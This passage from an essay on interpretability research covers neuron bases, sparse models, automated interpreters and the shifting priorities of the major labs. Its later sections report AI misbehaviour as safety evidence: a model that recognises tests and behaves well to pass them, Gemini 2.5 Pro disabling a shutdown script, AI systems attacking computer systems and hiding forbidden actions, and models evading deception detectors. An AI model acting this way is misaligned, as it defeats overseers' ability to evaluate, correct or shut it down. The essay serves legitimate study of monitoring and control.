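His evidence for language models is more preliminary. Their neurons can have positive or negative activity, and he judges each direction, or pole, separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. That leaves 2 to 4 per cent that nobody understands yet.

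These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts the result as a single job with offshoots. Almost any two ideas are related somehow, so it would be easy to invent such a history for a finished neuron. The argument is therefore stronger where he has watched the neuron grow. He also says the percentages change with the threshold for ignoring weak activity, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

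Goodfire stands to gain from the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Researchers outside Goodfire have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing circuits through neurons.

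In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. In both cases it adds the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

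Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts remained spread out, so the researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Labelling neurons has not yet explained complex behaviour, though readable neurons would be a good starting point. Early teams studying arithmetic and group multiplication described individual neurons well but missed how the neurons work together. Cammarata treats labels as a first step, to be followed by experiments on how neurons combine into circuits.

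### Pieces of weights, and models trained to be sparse

Features and neurons are values that a model computes along the way. The weights determine the steps between those values, so another option is to divide up the weights. Parameter decomposition writes a model's weights as a sum of simpler pieces:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ.

Parameter decomposition tries to divide a model's weights into pieces so that only a few matter for any one input. If a model both adds numbers and recalls capital cities, we should be able to delete the pieces for capitals without affecting the sums. Each piece would then be a candidate for one step of an algorithm, though someone would still have to work out what the step does. Leo Gao of OpenAI lists two versions of the method, APD and SPD, among the promising directions in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

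Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have instead trained models to be easier to interpret. In *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they force most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections. For each simple behaviour, they then ablate as many parts of the model as they can without losing the behaviour, by fixing each ablated part at its average value over the training text.

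The remaining circuits are much smaller than GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, which has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all, and doesn't cover the MLPs. Gao reports that the sparse models perform behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. He acknowledges that the comparison is a little unfair, because his team built new models instead of explaining an existing one. Neurons chosen at random from the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

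Sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, so the OpenAI team doesn't expect anyone to build a leading commercial model this way. The team hopes to scale the method up to a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Such a model could reveal algorithms that nobody has thought of, but we would still have to check whether ordinary models use them. Modest changes to a network's design switched its algorithm for modular addition, and forcing most of the weights to zero is a much larger change. One possible solution is to train a sparse model to match an existing model's internal values on a narrow set of inputs. The team has only preliminary results from using sparse models to explain an ordinary one.

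### Knowing what has been missed

Nobody knows how many algorithms a large model contains, and the answer would depend on how finely we divide its computation, but the number of parts gives a sense of scale. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles (two per neuron). If 2 to 4 per cent of the poles are not yet understood, roughly 65,000 to 130,000 remain. A group as small as the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found for addition in Llama would be easy to miss among that many.

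Averages can also hide what is missing. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some of the MLP units. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in these units on every run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This is good evidence that a small share of the activations accounts for most of the model's performance on ordinary text.

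Average loss is weaker evidence about rare mechanisms. Suppose a mechanism matters for one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 3. The average loss then rises by 0.0003. If the average was 2, that is an increase of 0.015 per cent, nearly 200 times smaller than the increase that Tigges and colleagues call modest. Researchers could therefore discard many such mechanisms without noticing.

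*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire pieces, makes a similar point. Its pseudonymous author asks which texts the results came from, because explanations are most valuable when they predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The author proposes harder tests, such as nonsense text, strange tokens that make models malfunction, and prompts designed to bypass safeguards.

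The most relevant proposal for unfamiliar algorithms is to invent a random process, show the model a series of observations from it and ask for the next one. The model would have to work out the pattern from the prompt, much as Park and colleagues' small transformers did with Markov chains. Neuron labels drawn from ordinary text might not describe what the neurons do in this task. testingthewaters also suggests that an explanation should, at minimum, help us predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

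Ablation is a poor way to search for undiscovered mechanisms because other parts of a model often compensate for the one removed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists this self-repair among the obstacles to explaining whole models.

Another way to estimate how much a search misses is to plant an algorithm in a model and count how often searchers find it. In an experiment that the DeepMind team recommends as a template, researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Sun and Toneva have already converted six programs into transformers, so it should be possible to hide an unusual program in a larger model. This would give a miss rate for planted algorithms. Algorithms that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find, and the rate wouldn't measure how many of them there are.

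Proving that nothing is missing would be much harder. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that even a perfect answer to one question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because models inherit so much detail from the world. Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether we might find good explanations for many small regions of the data but none that covers them all.

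### Who would do the work

In the early studies, experts could take months to explain a single circuit. The OpenAI team's sparse circuits often take a day, but even this is slow for a whole model. One person working 250 days a year would need 40 years to explain 10,000 such circuits.

AI agents can already do part of the job. Tigges and colleagues had agents experiment on individual neurons and briefly describe what they found. They also traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these small circuits into modes, each with its own function. Most neurons had a single mode or one dominant mode. Tracing circuits this way comes closer to describing an algorithm's steps than listing the texts that activate a neuron, because it includes how later neurons use the output.

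Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, automated a different task, which is reading a model's internal state directly. Their method trains two copies of a language model together:

1. One copy receives an activation vector from the model under study and writes a description of it.
2. The other copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.
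3. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

The tool doesn't require anyone to choose a variable in advance or label any data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool's descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team also had AI agents use the tool to investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

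These savings are real, but the agents described neurons and found the cause of bad behaviour, which are easier tasks than recovering an algorithm. A description of an activation can show that a model is representing the number 14 without showing how the model computed it. MIPS, which turned 32 of 62 tiny recurrent networks into working code, still provides the clearest success rate for recovering whole programs automatically.

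Agents may also share our blind spots. An agent that has read the literature on modular addition would probably have guessed, as people did, that Llama adds months on a circle. Its advantage is that it could cheaply test that guess against several others. But an automatic search would also have to do what people did in the line-breaking study, from choosing the task to noticing the curve. It might have to do this thousands of times, and somebody would need a way to check the results.

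### Testing explanations that nobody has time to read

Tigges and colleagues tested their agents' descriptions by giving them to another model and asking it to make predictions. Three of the tests show how much a description can do:

| Test | What the model does with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predicts whether the neuron will be active in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
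| Simulation | Predicts the neuron's activity token by token, where it is strongly active | Recovers 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron |
| Input synthesis | Writes text to activate the neuron | Stronger activity than anything in 10 billion tokens |

Despite the high detection figure, most positive predictions could be wrong if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the predictions are wrong for 5 per cent of both active and inactive passages. Among 100,000 passages, the predictor would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron is active. It would also pick out 4,995 of the others, so only about 2 per cent of its positive predictions would be right. It is also easier to distinguish the texts that activate a neuron most strongly from random texts than from similar texts that leave it inactive.

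Writing text that activates a neuron is a better test of cause and effect, since the text is new. But it can't show that a description of the neuron is complete. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, much more rarely, to tornadoes. A model given a description that mentioned only Colorado could still write text that activates the neuron strongly.

The simulation test comes closest to checking the neuron's role in the model. The experimenters remove the neuron's activity, substitute the predicted activity and measure how much of the damage from the removal this repairs. The 73 per cent is a share of the repairable damage, and it covers only strong activity. A full explanation would have to pass the same test with many neurons replaced at once. Small errors could then add up from layer to layer, as they did in the attempts to extend compact proofs to whole models.

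When a prediction fails, we also can't tell immediately whether the description was wrong or the model that applied it made a mistake. Automatic descriptions can be wrong in ways that make a neuron look worse than it is. Shone and Dunlap checked an earlier automatic description of the neuron that adds "John". It covered only what activates the neuron and never mentioned John. Cammarata found a similar error with a neuron for the Titanic. A tool that examined only the preceding text reported several unrelated jobs, but in many of those cases the neuron was predicting "boat" as the next word.

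These examples suggest that the very low scores from 2023 partly reflected poor tools. They are also a reason to be careful about the high scores from 2026, which come from newer tools with less of a track record. A general error rate for automatic interpreters would not mean much, because the rate depends on the neurons, the texts and the strictness of the test.

Natural language autoencoders need even more checking, because their training rewards descriptions that allow the vector to be rebuilt but doesn't directly reward accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, and they used other methods to confirm the examples from their audit. Anthropic's monitors already use tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, doesn't consider these tools reliable enough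 to be the main line of defence.

Gao thinks researchers should use much stricter tests. One is to replace a model's activations with values predicted from the explanations and require the model to work as well as before. Another is causal scrubbing, which replaces internal values with values from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct. He wrote in December 2025 that every existing method scored "precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone had devised. The simulation results from 2026 are progress on a weaker version of the first test. ARC's demand for mechanistic estimates is also strict, and nobody has met it even for a trained network with 432 parameters.

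### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The DeepMind team announced in December 2025 that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its priority is to help artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) go well, and it wants its work to pay off within about ten years. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety, then a "proxy task" that gives measurable feedback on progress towards it. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

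The team's evidence comes largely from its own disappointing results. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations. It now thinks it learned little from this, because nobody knew what a given amount of error meant for understanding the model. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders did prove useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

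Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a single direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from just one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

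In another case, the DeepMind team investigated a model's behaviour without needing to look inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

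This position counts against much of the research on unfamiliar algorithms. The team leaves toy models and very small language models out of the settings it recommends for open-ended exploration, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It allows exceptions but holds them to a higher standard.

One critic replied that the most important scientific discoveries rarely have a predictable use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by predicting its uses. The team says this might be true and agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. But it expects curiosity-driven work to attract too many people, because researchers enjoy it.

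The team also describes what would count against its position. It would welcome a complicated method from ambitious research if the method verifiably worked on an important task. It says anyone confident that AGI is far off, or will be very different from today's language models, has less reason to share its priorities. A more accurate dictionary alone wouldn't change its mind, since it no longer accepts lower error as evidence of progress.

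### The case for full understanding

Gao replied the same month, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He compares pragmatic work to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. This can work, but each experiment gives little information, while a debugger may show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He thinks full understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when a model might be hiding its aims.

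Gao's other argument is that future AI will probably differ from today's models, and knowing why a safety method works helps us predict when it will stop working. He accepts that methods like weight-sparse training can't be applied directly to the largest models, but he expects small models to reveal recurring patterns that make the next size up easier to interpret. As a next step, he proposes an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

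The evidence for this position is that circuits shrank between 2022 and 2025, and that there are strict tests with plenty of room for improvement. The smaller circuits are a real advance, but they come from simple behaviours that the team selected, in models built to be readable. They show that understanding models can become much easier under favourable conditions, but they are weaker evidence on whether it can keep up with the growth of commercial models.

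A commenter who used to be more optimistic now thinks that self-repair makes robust explanations hard in practice as well as in theory. The commenter adds that if researchers settle for explanations that are just more reliable than the alternatives, the result is hard to distinguish from pragmatic work.

A supporter of Gao's position gives a different reason for persisting. Suppose a company uses a detector for deception and keeps changing its model until the detector finds nothing. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have become better at evading the detector. Someone who understood what caused the deception could correct it directly. The supporter also thinks AI may do much of the work, so methods that seem limited today could still produce results in ten years.

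Gao doesn't name a result that would make him give up, and he accepts that full understanding may be impossible. By his own standard, the most damaging evidence would be if methods improved on weak tests for several years but still scored zero on strict ones. An interpretable GPT-1 that made GPT-2 no easier to understand would also undermine his argument for starting small.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

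Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models into interpretable parts and describe how the parts work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying models at other levels of abstraction. Fully describing a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has gone better.

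Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what safety work needs now. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

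This evidence supports looking inside models, but it doesn't show how deeply we need to understand them. A monitor may only need to detect that a model believes it is being tested, not the steps that led to that belief. If such monitors began to miss bad behaviour because the important information was in those steps, Anthropic would have a practical reason to return to studying mechanisms. That return would be less urgent if there were evidence that models' written reasoning remained reliable. Lindsey's team has also kept some of the older style of research. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he finds practical tasks useful for confirming a result at the end, but not particularly helpful while exploring.

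The new work on neurons could weaken part of the case for both shifts. The DeepMind team named superposition as an obstacle to explaining whole networks, and Cammarata's results suggest that it may be a smaller obstacle than most researchers thought. The results don't remove the other obstacles on the team's list, such as self-repair and the complexity of models that use tools over many steps. To meet the team's own standard, researchers would have to show that reading neurons beats simpler methods at a task such as finding a hidden goal.
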